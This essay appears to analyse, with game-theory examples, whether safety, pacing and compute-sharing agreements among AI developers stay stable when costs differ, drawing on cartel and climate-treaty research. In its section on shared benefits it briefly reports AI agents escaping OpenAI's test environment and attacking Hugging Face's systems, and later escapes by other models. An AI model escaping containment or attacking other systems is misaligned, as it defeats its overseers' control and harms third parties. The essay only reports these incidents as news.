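# Can safety and compute-sharing agreements among AI developers last when costs fall unevenly?

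## Agreements among AI developers and what they cost

AI developers, the companies and laboratories that train advanced AI models, compete for customers, staff, chips and the lead in what their models can do. To improve safety, some have also made or proposed agreements with one another to test models in a common way, hold back a model that looks too dangerous, slow development, let outsiders inspect their work, or share computing power. Most of these agreements are voluntary, and they burden some developers more than others. A rule that delays one developer by a few weeks may cause another to lose its place in the market. Economists and political scientists have long studied this problem in climate treaties, cartels and arms control, and most of the theory that applies to AI developers comes from that work.

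### Three kinds of agreement

Some agreements set common safety practices or limit the pace of development. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Zhipu of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. According to FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*, each company promised to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its models, to name the risks it would treat as intolerable, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below its thresholds. The companies set those thresholds themselves, with advice from governments and others, so the agreement sets no common limit on risk. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published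 or updated such frameworks in 2025, and noted that most risk management initiatives remained voluntary.

A pacing agreement goes further and limits how fast AI capabilities advance, so that safety work can keep up. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) asked how developers could pause together if one of them found that a model had sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The idea became prominent in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) described what developers might do in practice. Each developer would log its computing jobs, separate the work that improves capabilities from the rest, and publish the share of computing power each receives, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In their example, a developer spends 66% of its computing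 power on capabilities research without pacing and 20% with it.

Other agreements give outsiders access to a developer's models or premises. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot exercise, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites as an example of joint safety testing. Anthropic has since promised independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops, and OpenAI said it would follow, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times).

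Developers could also pool computing power, the specialised chips and data centres they use to train and run models. Felstead proposes sharing it for safety work, which would speed up testing, help smaller laboratories, and keep safety research from losing out when chips are scarce. Felstead leaves the terms of any formal agreement to later work. Those terms matter a good deal because the developers that contribute chips may not be the ones that use them.

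### What a member pays

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, conceded in September 2026 that monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) "have significant costs", though he thought pacing was well worth them. Anthropic gave a detailed example two months later, although it acted alone and under no agreement. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the company had postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

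Delay costs a developer revenue, because whatever the new model would have earned in its first weeks comes later or goes to a competitor. It also weakens the developer's competitive position. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", as quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that the delay did little harm, since the shares had slid the week before and Reuters reported the same day that the company was planning an announcement about encryption.

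When all the developers in an agreement wait six weeks, their order stays the same, and each loses ground only to developers outside the agreement. For US companies, those outsiders include Chinese developers, which Amodei said were rarely more than six to twelve months behind.

Safety work also takes people and chips away from other uses. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment (making models act in line with human values and intent), security and monitoring. It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Chips taken off capabilities research can be used for other work. In Dean and Larsen's example, the developer that paces itself uses 51% of its computing power to serve customers, which brings in money immediately, but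 it gives up the better model it would otherwise have had later.

Auditors are another cost. The signatories of the White House Accord, a voluntary AI safety statement from September 2026, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The fee is probably minor for Anthropic, whose stock offering raised $81 billion, but it would be a greater burden for a small laboratory.

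Disclosure may harm a developer more than the auditor's fee does. Dean and Larsen's logs would link research jobs to the code and datasets behind them, which are among the things a developer least wants a rival to see. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists trade secrets among the legal risks of taking part. Even a published summary can inform competitors. Anthropic let researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review internal data and interview staff. METR then published an estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

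### Private and shared benefits

Safety measures also bring benefits, though a developer keeps only some of them. Fewer accidents mean fewer repairs, lawsuits and interruptions, and customers may prefer a supplier they trust. A developer has reason to pursue these private benefits even without an agreement. Felstead allows that developers may have some profit motive for safety if the market demands it or they fear costly regulation, but argues that fierce competition can distort the calculation.

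The shared benefits also reach competitors and the public. The largest is a lower risk of a disaster that would harm everyone, whichever developer caused it. Another is public trust in the industry. Bengio and colleagues warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode that trust and hinder AI adoption.

A developer that prevents an accident spares its rivals some of the damage, but they don't compensate it. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing them. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused part of its training. The consequences extended to other AI companies. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reported that in November, after dozens of incidents in which models escaped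 test environments, California's governor released recommendations for binding standards on all AI companies.

### Two developers and two games

A payoff is what an outcome is worth to one party, counting all its costs and benefits. Suppose developers A and B have promised each other to carry out the same safety measure. Keeping the promise costs a developer 3, and if both break it, each gets a payoff of 0. The table uses illustrative numbers to show the payoffs under two assumptions about the benefit. In the middle column, each developer's measure is worth 2 to A and 2 to B, whether or not the other developer keeps its promise. In the right-hand column, the measures are together worth 4 to each developer if both carry them out and nothing if only one does, as when one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster.

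| Choices | Each measure helps on its own (prisoner's dilemma) | The measures help only together (stag hunt) |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | A 1, B 1 | A 1, B 1 |
| A complies, B breaches | A −1, B 2 | A −3, B 0 |
| A breaches, B complies | A 2, B −1 | A 0, B −3 |
| Both breach | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |

In the middle column, if A complies, B gets 2 by breaching and 1 by complying. If A breaches, B gets 0 by breaching and −1 by complying. B therefore does better by breaching whatever A does. A faces the same choice, so both breach and get 0, although both would get 1 if they complied. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual breach is its only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither party can gain by changing its own choice alone. Each party is tempted to free-ride, that is, to benefit from the other's compliance while avoiding the burden of complying itself.

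The right-hand column is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. B now does better to comply if A complies (1 against 0) and to breach if A breaches (0 against −3). Mutual compliance and mutual breach are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each developer expects of the other. If B thinks A will comply with probability *p*, complying is worth *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3, on average, while breaching is worth 0. B therefore complies only if it is more than 75% confident that A will. In the prisoner's dilemma, breaching is worth 1 more than complying at every value of *p*, so B breaches however confident it is in A. Reassurance can therefore save an agreement in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma a penalty or reward has to change the payoffs.

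Competition can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If a developer that breaches alone also takes customers worth 2 from its compliant rival, its payoff in the right-hand column rises from 0 to 2, which is more than the 1 from complying. Private benefits have the opposite effect. If the safety measure brings the developer that adopts it more than 1 in extra customer trust or avoided accidents, complying is the better choice in the middle column whatever the rival does. That may be why Anthropic could delay on its own, though it may also have hoped that others would follow.

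Felstead quotes a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues that describes the race to the bottom on safety among AI developers as a collective action problem, in which all would be better off cooperating but each believes it is in its interest to defect. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, as saying that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

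Complying alone is the worst outcome in both columns, so a developer's refusal to go first does not settle which one applies. Better evidence would come from a developer that was sure its rivals would comply and had to decide whether to do the same. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps to create common knowledge that coordination may be needed. That hope makes most sense in a stag hunt. Other signatories doubted that the payoffs from slowing down are positive at all. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

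### When the total rises and one member loses

In the table, both developers have the same costs. Suppose instead that the benefits stay as they are in the right-hand column, but compliance costs A only 1 and B 5. If both comply, A gains 3 and B loses 1. The total rises by 2, but B would do better with no agreement even if it were certain that A would comply, so more trust would not help. The question is when such an agreement can last, and what could make it worthwhile for B.

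When A and B are citizens or firms subject to the same law, a government can order B to comply, fine B for a breach, or tax A and compensate B. AI developers often have no authority over them with those powers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms, and OpenAI has publicly confirmed the work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) noted that the body's enforcement powers remained undefined. Its membership was also unsettled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026) reported that the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of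 open-source models.

Governments may eventually provide the missing authority. The Californian recommendations would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model, and Amodei has asked for a federal power to pause development. Both were still proposals at the start of December 2026. No single state or national government could bind all the signatories of the Seoul commitments, because they come from the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere.

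Existing US law may even prevent such agreements. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction of output under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. If the court found that restricting production was the agreement's sole purpose, a safety justification would be unlikely to save it. Plaintiffs have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, alleging that they agreed to slow the improvement of their products, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption before it addresses safety, and much safety work requires no agreement to hold back products. Agreements that do hold back products are less dependable because of the legal risk. Courts generally do not enforce illegal contracts, so a developer that slowed down could not count on suing a rival that did not. No one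 can tax A for B's benefit either, so B has to trust A to pay voluntarily.

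## What makes an agreement stable

When no authority can order developers to comply, an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member keeps it only because it prefers that to breaking it. This preference depends on whether the member expects the others to carry on or stop too if it breaks the agreement or leaves. Economists use four main tests of stability, and the same agreement can pass some and fail others, largely because the tests are based on different assumptions about how the other members would respond.

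### Three developers and one practice

Suppose developers A, B and C consider an agreement under which every member adopts a safety practice. Each developer that adopts it gives a benefit of 4 to every developer, including itself. Adoption costs A and B 6 each and C 11. These numbers are illustrative. The table leaves out cases that differ from a listed case only by swapping A and B.

| Who adopts | A | B | C | Total |
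|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 6 | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| B and C | 8 | 2 | −3 | 7 |
| B alone | 4 | −2 | 4 | 6 |
| C alone | 4 | 4 | −7 | 1 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No developer would adopt the practice alone, since it would give up at least 6 and get back 4. The total is highest when all three adopt.

Suppose also that the agreement binds its members equally, so that if one leaves, the other two either both continue or both stop, whichever gives them the higher joint payoff. If C leaves, A and B continue because they still gain 2 each. C then gets 8. If A leaves, B would gain 2 by continuing but C would lose 3, a joint loss of 1, so they both stop and A gets 0. The same happens if B leaves, so only C has a reason to leave.

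### Better than no agreement

The participation condition requires that a party gain at least as much by joining as by staying out. In the simplest case, staying out means there is no agreement at all. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, call an agreement "profitable" if every member does at least as well under it as it would if nobody cooperated. The three developers get 6, 6 and 1 with their agreement and 0 each without it, so the agreement meets the condition.

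An agreement that fails this test has little chance of lasting, because at least one party would be better off if nobody signed. Passing the test isn't enough, though, because C may be able to stay out while A and B adopt the practice, which would give it 8 instead of the 1 it gets by joining.

### Staying in when the others would carry on

The usual test for this problem comes from research on cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) studies an industry of identical firms in which some form a cartel and restrict output to raise the price. Firms outside the cartel sell at the same high price without restricting their own output, so they always earn more than the members. The economist George Stigler remarked in 1950 that the promoter of a merger gets almost every encouragement from other firms "except participation".

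A cartel can last even when outsiders earn more than members, because a firm that leaves lowers the price it will receive. Let *M*(*k*) be a member's profit and *O*(*k*) an outsider's when the cartel has *k* members. The cartel is internally stable if *M*(*k*) ≥ *O*(*k* − 1), meaning that no member gains by leaving, given how the remaining members would then act. It is externally stable if *M*(*k* + 1) ≤ *O*(*k*), meaning that no outsider gains by joining.

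d'Aspremont and his co-authors proved that a finite number of such firms always has at least one stable cartel size. Start with a cartel of one firm, which does better than it would with no cartel. If no outsider wants to join, the cartel is stable. If one does, add it. The larger cartel must be internally stable, since the firm that has just joined prefers being inside and all the firms are alike. Repeat until nobody wants to join or no firm is left outside. The stable cartel may be small, however. In their numerical example, it has exactly three members whenever the industry has four or more firms. When there are so many firms that one departure has no effect on the price, no cartel is stable.

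An agreement among all three developers fails the internal test because C gets 8 by leaving and 1 by staying. An agreement between only A and B passes both tests. If either left, the other would stop and both would get 0 instead of 2. C would lose 7 by joining.

An agreement can be harder to sustain when the practice it requires is cheaper, because a developer that leaves may be able to count on the others to continue. For example, if adoption cost each of three developers 6, each would get 6 under the full agreement but 8 by leaving, because the other two would carry on. If adoption cost each of them 9, each would get only 3 under the full agreement, but none would leave. The other two would lose money by continuing, so they would stop, and the developer that left would get 0.

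### Barrett's small treaties

Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco applied the cartel test to pollution treaties in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (1993). They found that stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. Barrett similarly concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that when many countries share a resource, a treaty that no third party can enforce does little better than no cooperation.

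Barrett worked through an example with ten identical countries in a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Each country can cut its pollution. If country *i* cuts by *q* and all ten together cut by *Q*, its payoff is 10*Q* − 0.125*q*². Each further unit it cuts gives every country a benefit of 10 and costs country *i* 0.25*q*. A country that considers only itself cuts until that cost equals its own benefit, at *q* = 40. The *k* countries that sign a treaty maximise their joint payoff, so each counts the benefit to all *k* and cuts by 40*k*.

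| Signatories | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 5 | 7,000 | 11,800 | 94,000 |
| 6 | 8,800 | 15,800 | 116,000 |
| 7 | 11,000 | 20,600 | 138,800 |
| 8 | 13,600 | 26,200 | 161,200 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

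With four signatories, each gets 5,600 but could get 6,200 by leaving while the other three stay. With three, each gets 4,600 whether it stays or leaves, so it has no reason to leave. Three is the largest stable number of signatories. The treaty raises the total from 38,000 to 57,200, and this increase is only 12% of the gain available from full cooperation.

An agreement is stable with at most three signatories. Measured in units of 40, an outsider cuts by 1 and each of *k* signatories cuts by *k*. When a signatory leaves, its own cut falls from *k* to 1 and the others reduce theirs from *k* to *k* − 1, so the total falls by 2(*k* − 1). With payoffs scaled to match, the country that leaves loses a benefit of 2(*k* − 1) and saves costs of (*k*² − 1)/2. The country gains by leaving if the saving exceeds the lost benefit, which simplifies to *k* > 3. The others punish the exit by cutting less,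 but as *k* rises, this punishment grows more slowly than the saving.

The number of countries doesn't affect the result of this calculation, so the treaty has three members whether the world has four countries or a hundred. But the share of the possible gain that the treaty achieves depends heavily on that number. With three parties, everyone joins and the treaty achieves the whole gain. With four it achieves 67%, with five 45%, and with 16, the number of companies that signed the Seoul commitments, about 5%. Barrett's pessimism therefore applies more to agreements across the whole AI industry than to a pact among the three or four developers with the most advanced models.

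The result also depends on the formulas used for costs and benefits, and when Barrett tried others, the number of signatories ranged from none to all of the countries. But he consistently found that with many countries, a self-enforcing treaty adds little to global welfare. Where many do sign, full cooperation would have been only slightly better than no cooperation. This is because one country's exit barely harms the others, so they have no interest in imposing more than a small punishment.

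Barrett's countries are also identical, unlike AI developers, but Carraro and Siniscalco report that simulations with unequal countries confirmed the main results. Inequality does settle who stays out. Barrett's example leaves this open because all ten countries would rather be outsiders than signatories. Among the three developers, C is the obvious one to stay out because it pays the most.

### If others leave too

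In Barrett's example, a country that leaves expects the remaining signatories to stay and adjust their cuts. It might instead expect others to leave too. Game theorists call a party farsighted if it considers the whole chain of reactions to its exit (see Finus's 2008 survey, *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*).

With Barrett's figures, treaties of more than three countries can be stable if countries are farsighted, leave one at a time and cannot return. If one country left a treaty of five, another would follow and the treaty would settle at three. The first country to leave would end up with 6,200, less than the 7,000 it had as a member, so it stays. A treaty of eight is stable for the same reason. One exit would set off others until five members were left, and the first country to leave would get 11,800 instead of the 13,600 it had as a member.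 A treaty of nine or ten would shrink to eight. Eight signatories achieve 76% of the possible gain, compared with 12% for three.

Foresight doesn't stop C from leaving the three-developer agreement. After C leaves, neither A nor B wants to follow, because whichever left next would end the agreement and lose the 2 it still gains from it. C can therefore count on getting 8 if it leaves.

The members could also agree in advance that the agreement lapses if anyone leaves. Carraro and Siniscalco point out that internal stability is then the same as the participation condition. C would stay, because it would get 1 by staying and 0 by leaving. They suggest writing such a rule into environmental agreements, as the European Union's Maastricht treaty did. But once C had left, A and B would want to ignore the rule, since they would each gain 2 by carrying on.

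Models that assume a single agreement may be too narrow for AI, because American and Chinese developers might form separate ones. In the models that Carraro and Siniscalco review, countries that can form several agreements usually split into several coalitions and never form one that includes everybody. In one version, they divide into groups of three.

### Groups that could do better alone

Internal stability concerns departures by one party at a time. The core, a concept from cooperative game theory, also covers departures by groups. It is the set of outcomes in which no group of parties could make all its members better off by acting on its own.

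The simplest case is an agreement that benefits only its participants. Suppose any two developers could save 8 between them by sharing a testing facility, and all three could save 10. Every pair must receive at least 8, or it will leave the third developer out. Adding up the three pairs counts each developer twice, so the three would need at least 24/2 = 12 in all, but they have only 10. However they divide the savings, some pair can do better alone, so the core is empty. Ray's *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements* uses a general version of this example and shows that, for identical parties, the core is nonempty only if the full group earns at least as much per head as any smaller group. Here a pair earns 4 per head and the trio 3.33.

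A safety practice is harder to analyse because outsiders benefit too, so what a group can get by leaving depends on what everyone else does. Finus describes a common version of the core in which the others stop cooperating and each acts for itself. Under that assumption, the payoffs of 6, 6 and 1 are in the core. C alone would get 0, and A and B together would get 2 each. A and C together would get at most 2 in total, if only A adopted the practice, compared with the 7 they have now.

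This reverses the result of the internal stability test only because A and B now stop when C leaves, though each would lose 2 by doing so. Ray makes a similar objection to a harsher version, in which the outsiders do whatever hurts the departing group most. There is no obvious reason for the outsiders to do this or for a departing group to fear it.

*Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs* (Tulkens, 1997) contrasts two schools of thought. Barrett, Carraro and Siniscalco expect small stable coalitions, while economists working with the core hold that an agreement among all countries can be stable. The disagreement persists in computer models of climate policy. *Transferable and non transferable utility implementations of coalitional stability in integrated assessment* (Kornek, Lessmann and Tulkens, 2014) reports that full cooperation with suitable payments lies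 in the core of a model called CWS. In another model, WITCH, payments could hold some smaller groups together but not all the regions, because a region that left could expect the rest to keep cooperating. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't exact.

Finus argues that the core does little to explain why global environmental cooperation so often fails, because the punishment it assumes is so strong. That seems right for AI developers too. A developer considering an exit would want to know whether its rivals would abandon a practice that still benefits them, and the core assumes they would.

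### Keeping the agreement over time

A party can free-ride by leaving an agreement openly or by remaining a member and not complying. Finus notes that most models deal with only one of these, either assuming that members comply or taking the membership as given. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, writes that a treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance.

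Compliance is easiest to study as a repeated game. Suppose the three developers decide in every period whether to adopt the practice, and any breach ends adoption permanently. The others learn of a breach only at the end of the period, so a developer that breaches while they comply, whether A, B or C, gets 8 in that period and 0 from then on.

Let δ be the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a developer gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. A developer that gets *u* in every period by complying values the whole stream at *u* + δ*u* + δ²*u* + …, which equals *u*/(1 − δ). It complies if this is at least 8, or

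δ ≥ 1 − *u*/8.

A and B each have a *u* of 6 and need a discount factor of at least 1/4, while C has a *u* of 1 and needs at least 7/8. All three have the same temptation to breach, but C has much less to lose. If all developers have the same discount factor, it must be high enough for the member that gains least. At 0.8, the agreement would fail because of C, even though A and B would easily comply.

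Dividing the total equally would give each developer 13/3 per period. If A and B pay C its share only after C has performed, a developer that breaches still gets 8 once and nothing afterwards, and the common requirement falls to 1 − 13/24 = 11/24, or about 0.46. No other division lowers it further, because any other would leave at least one developer with less than 13/3.

The length of a period matters as much as the developers' patience. If the others need a year to discover a breach and respond, C must value next year's payoff at 87.5% or more of this year's. If they need only three months, C must value next quarter's payoff at 87.5% or more of this quarter's, which works out to about 59% over a year. The discount factor also reflects the chance that the agreement ends for some other reason, such as a bankruptcy, a new law or a decisive lead for one developer. If C thinks that chance is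 above one in eight per period, it will breach even if it otherwise cares about the future as much as the present. A and B, if equally patient, would keep to the agreement at a chance of up to three in four.

All these figures assume that A and B stop adopting after a breach. If they continued as a pair, C would get 8 in every period, and no discount factor would be high enough to make it comply. The section on punishing breaches discusses whether the threat to stop adopting is credible.

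### Groups that break or forgive together

The thresholds above also assume that each developer deviates alone. In *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, Ali and Liu (2026) allow any group to deviate together. Its members can agree on their actions in the current period but cannot bind themselves for later ones, and they deviate only if every member gains once the consequences are counted.

The threat to end cooperation for good after a breach often fails this test. In Ali and Liu's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate, 0 if neither does and 3 for defecting alone. If each acts alone, this threat sustains cooperation at any discount factor of at least 1/3. But once the punishment has begun, both players would gain by cooperating for a period. They would get 2 instead of 0 in that period and could expect only 0 afterwards either way. They would therefore abandon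 the punishment together, so the threat doesn't deter a player that foresees this.

The three developers have the same problem. While all three comply, no set of members gains by breaching together. For instance, if A and B both stopped complying, they would get at most 4 each instead of 6. The problem arises after C breaches, because A and B could then adopt the practice together and get 2 each, with nothing further to lose.

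Ali and Liu's solution is to punish only one member, a "scapegoat", of any group that deviates. They illustrate it with three people who choose each month who will share a room for two. Ann would most like to live with Bella, Bella with Carol, and Carol with Ann. Each gets 3 from living with her favourite, 2 from living with the other and 1 from living alone. Whichever pair forms, one of the two would rather move in with the person left out, who would agree, so no arrangement is stable if they choose only once. Suppose Ann and Bella share. If Bella leaves for Carol, Carol moves in with Ann the next month and Bella lives alone from then on. Bella would get 3 once and then 1 every month, which is no better than getting 2 every month if her discount factor is at least 1/2. Bella therefore has no reason to leave, and Carol can't move in with her without her consent.

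The developers could agree that if A and B resume adoption while C is being punished, A will be punished next and B will not. A would then refuse to resume, and B would lose 2 by adopting alone. Ali and Liu prove that such schemes can sustain any outcome that gives each party more than it can secure for itself, provided that the parties are patient enough and no two have exactly the same interests. The payoffs of 6, 6 and 1 qualify, since each exceeds 0 and A and B would each prefer the other to bear the cost. Their proof doesn't establish how patient the developers must be, but the requirement can't be below 7/8, because the worst punishment C can suffer is to get 0 forever.

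Secret payments make punishment harder. Ali and Liu consider a firm that can buy everything it needs from either of two suppliers. The purchase is worth 10 to the firm, and the suppliers have no costs. If they trade only once, the firm keeps the whole 10 because it can play one supplier off against the other. In repeated trade with a discount factor of 2/3, a split of 4 for the firm and 3 for each supplier can last. If the firm offers one supplier a separate deal that leaves the firm at least 4 that period, accepting it would mean both suppliers get nothing from then on, so the supplier refuses. If the deal leaves the firm less than 4, the others ignore it, and the firm earns less than it would have under the split.

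This split lasts only if everyone can see who paid whom. Otherwise the firm can give the supplier the whole 10 in the period of the deal and keep everything afterwards. Averaged over time, the supplier gets 3.33 instead of 3 and the firm gets 6.67 instead of 4, so both have reason to abandon the split. Ali and Liu show that any group able to pay its members secretly must receive at least the total it could secure as a single party. In this example, only outcomes in the core meet that condition.

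Developers could pay one another secretly by buying computing power under confidential contracts. If A, B and C could all make secret payments together, their total would not stay below 13 even after a breach, because they would always find a way to return to 13 and share the gain. They could then no longer punish C by ending adoption, and would instead have to keep the practice going and give C a smaller share.

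### Stable agreements that achieve little

A stable agreement can still be a poor one. Having no agreement is stable if the developers choose only once, because none of them gains by adopting the practice alone. The agreement between A and B is also stable and achieves 12 of the possible 13, but two-thirds of that goes to the developer that does nothing. In Barrett's example, the stable treaty misses most of the possible gain.

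An agreement that requires nothing of its members is the easiest to keep, so a long list of signatories who all stay is weak evidence that an agreement has changed what they do. About 150 countries signed the 1992 climate convention, and Barrett asked whether such treaties achieve full cooperation or "merely codify the non-cooperative outcomes". Finus thinks almost every country signed because the convention declared good intentions without obliging any of them to cut emissions by a specific amount. The Seoul commitments may have attracted 16 companies for a similar reason, since each company sets its own risk thresholds.

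The tests also count only the parties' own payoffs. A price-fixing cartel can be stable at its customers' expense. A safety agreement may fail even though it benefits the public, because most of the people it protects have no say in whether it lasts. C's departure reduces the developers' total by only 1. If C's adoption would also have spared the public harm worth 20, the total loss is 21, but C has no incentive to stay for the sake of the 20 because it isn't part of C's payoff.

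## Why costs fall unevenly and how developers respond

In the three-developer example, C was the most likely to leave because adoption cost it nearly twice as much as it cost A or B. Real developers differ in their position in the race, how hard it is to make their models safe, their size, and how dangerous they think AI is. Any of these differences can make the same rule cost one developer far more than another.

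### Position in the race

As an illustration, suppose developer A's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability and developer B's scores 80. A gains 10 points a month and B gains 15, so B would catch up after four months. The table shows where they would stand then under two rules that apply identically to both.

| Rule | A after four months | B after four months |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 140 | 140 |
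| Both pause for four months | 100 | 80 |
| Neither may go above 110 | 110 | 110 |

B would prefer the cap, because under the pause it loses its chance to catch up. A would prefer the pause, because under the cap it has to stop after one month while B continues for two, and so it loses its lead. American and Chinese developers might disagree in the same way, since the Chinese companies are mostly behind.

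A developer with a long lead can also use some of it for safety and stay ahead. If a safety practice takes two months, a developer that is six months ahead can adopt it alone and still finish first, but a one-month lead would be too short.

### The cost of making a model safe

Some models are harder to make safe than others. A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can do neither for copies that other people have downloaded. A rule requiring developers to monitor use might lead the first company to hire a few more staff but force the second to change its business.

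Developers also differ in how much an accident would cost them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a single AI provider and several competing firms that build products on its model. The provider and the firms can all pay for extra safety training. In an extension with unequal firms, firm *i*'s cost per unit sold is

*a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ/(*k*ᵢ + *n*^ρ)^β.

Here *k*ᵢ is the firm's own safety data and *n* is the provider's, and ρ is below 1 because the provider's data are less useful to the firm than its own. The exponent β sets how quickly accidents fall as data accumulate, *b*ᵢ reflects how much accidents cost the firm, and *a*ᵢ covers its other costs. The firm adds data until the sum in brackets reaches (β*b*ᵢ*A*ᵢ/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is the price of a unit of data and *A*ᵢ is proportional to the firm's sales. If the provider's data alone bring the sum to that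 level, the firm adds nothing.

Suppose β = 1 and λ = 1, and *b*ᵢ*A*ᵢ is 100 for firm X and 25 for firm Y. X wants a total of 10 and Y a total of 5. If the provider supplies 4, X buys 6 more and Y buys 1. A rule that requires a total of 8 does not affect X, which already exceeds it. Y has to buy another 3 units, which save it only 25/5 − 25/8 = 1.875 in accident costs, so it loses 1.125. Whether Y is the smaller firm or has less to lose from an accident, the burden of the minimum falls entirely on Y because it would otherwise have done less.

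The provider may invest less in safety training than would be best for the industry as a whole, because the training benefits every firm that uses its model and the provider recovers only part of that benefit through fees. Tsoy covers ordinary failures such as toxic output and bad advice, but not catastrophic risks. Tsoy also leaves out the race between rival developers, which an agreement among them would have to deal with.

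### Company size

Fixed costs take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $2 million audit costs 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20% for one that earns $10 million. The same applies to safety staff, documentation and monitoring equipment.

Percentage limits avoid this problem but can leave small developers unable to compete. In Dean and Larsen's example, every developer may use 20% of its computing power for capabilities research. A developer with 500,000 chips could then use 100,000 for research, while one with 20,000 chips could use only 4,000, which may be too few to train a competitive model.

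Delay can hurt a large company more than a start-up, or the reverse. A large company loses more revenue in absolute terms when it postpones a product, while a start-up with few customers loses little revenue but may run out of money before it has anything to sell.

### Beliefs about risk

Suppose a safety practice costs each developer 3 and halves the chance of a disaster that would cost each of them 100. A developer that puts the chance at 10% expects to save 5 and gains 2 overall. A developer that puts it at 2% expects to save 1 and loses 2. The second developer will decide based on its own estimate, even though that estimate may be wrong.

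Beliefs are harder to check than revenue or chips, so a developer that fears a disaster can claim to think it unlikely in the hope of getting easier terms. Evidence may bring honest estimates closer together, but it won't remove the incentive to understate the risk.

A developer's willingness to join an agreement also depends on whether it expects to win the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments that either pause completely or race towards superintelligence with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A frontrunner that is confident of winning may choose to race, but uncertainty about the technology weakens that motive because neither side can be sure of winning. Two developers with the same view of the danger may therefore disagree about whether to join an agreement because they judge their own chances differently.

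### Collusion among unequal firms

Economists have studied unequal partners most closely in cartels. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, explains why firms with different costs find it harder to collude. Such firms disagree about the price, because a firm with low costs prefers a lower one. A low-cost firm also gains more from undercutting its partners and has less to fear from a price war.

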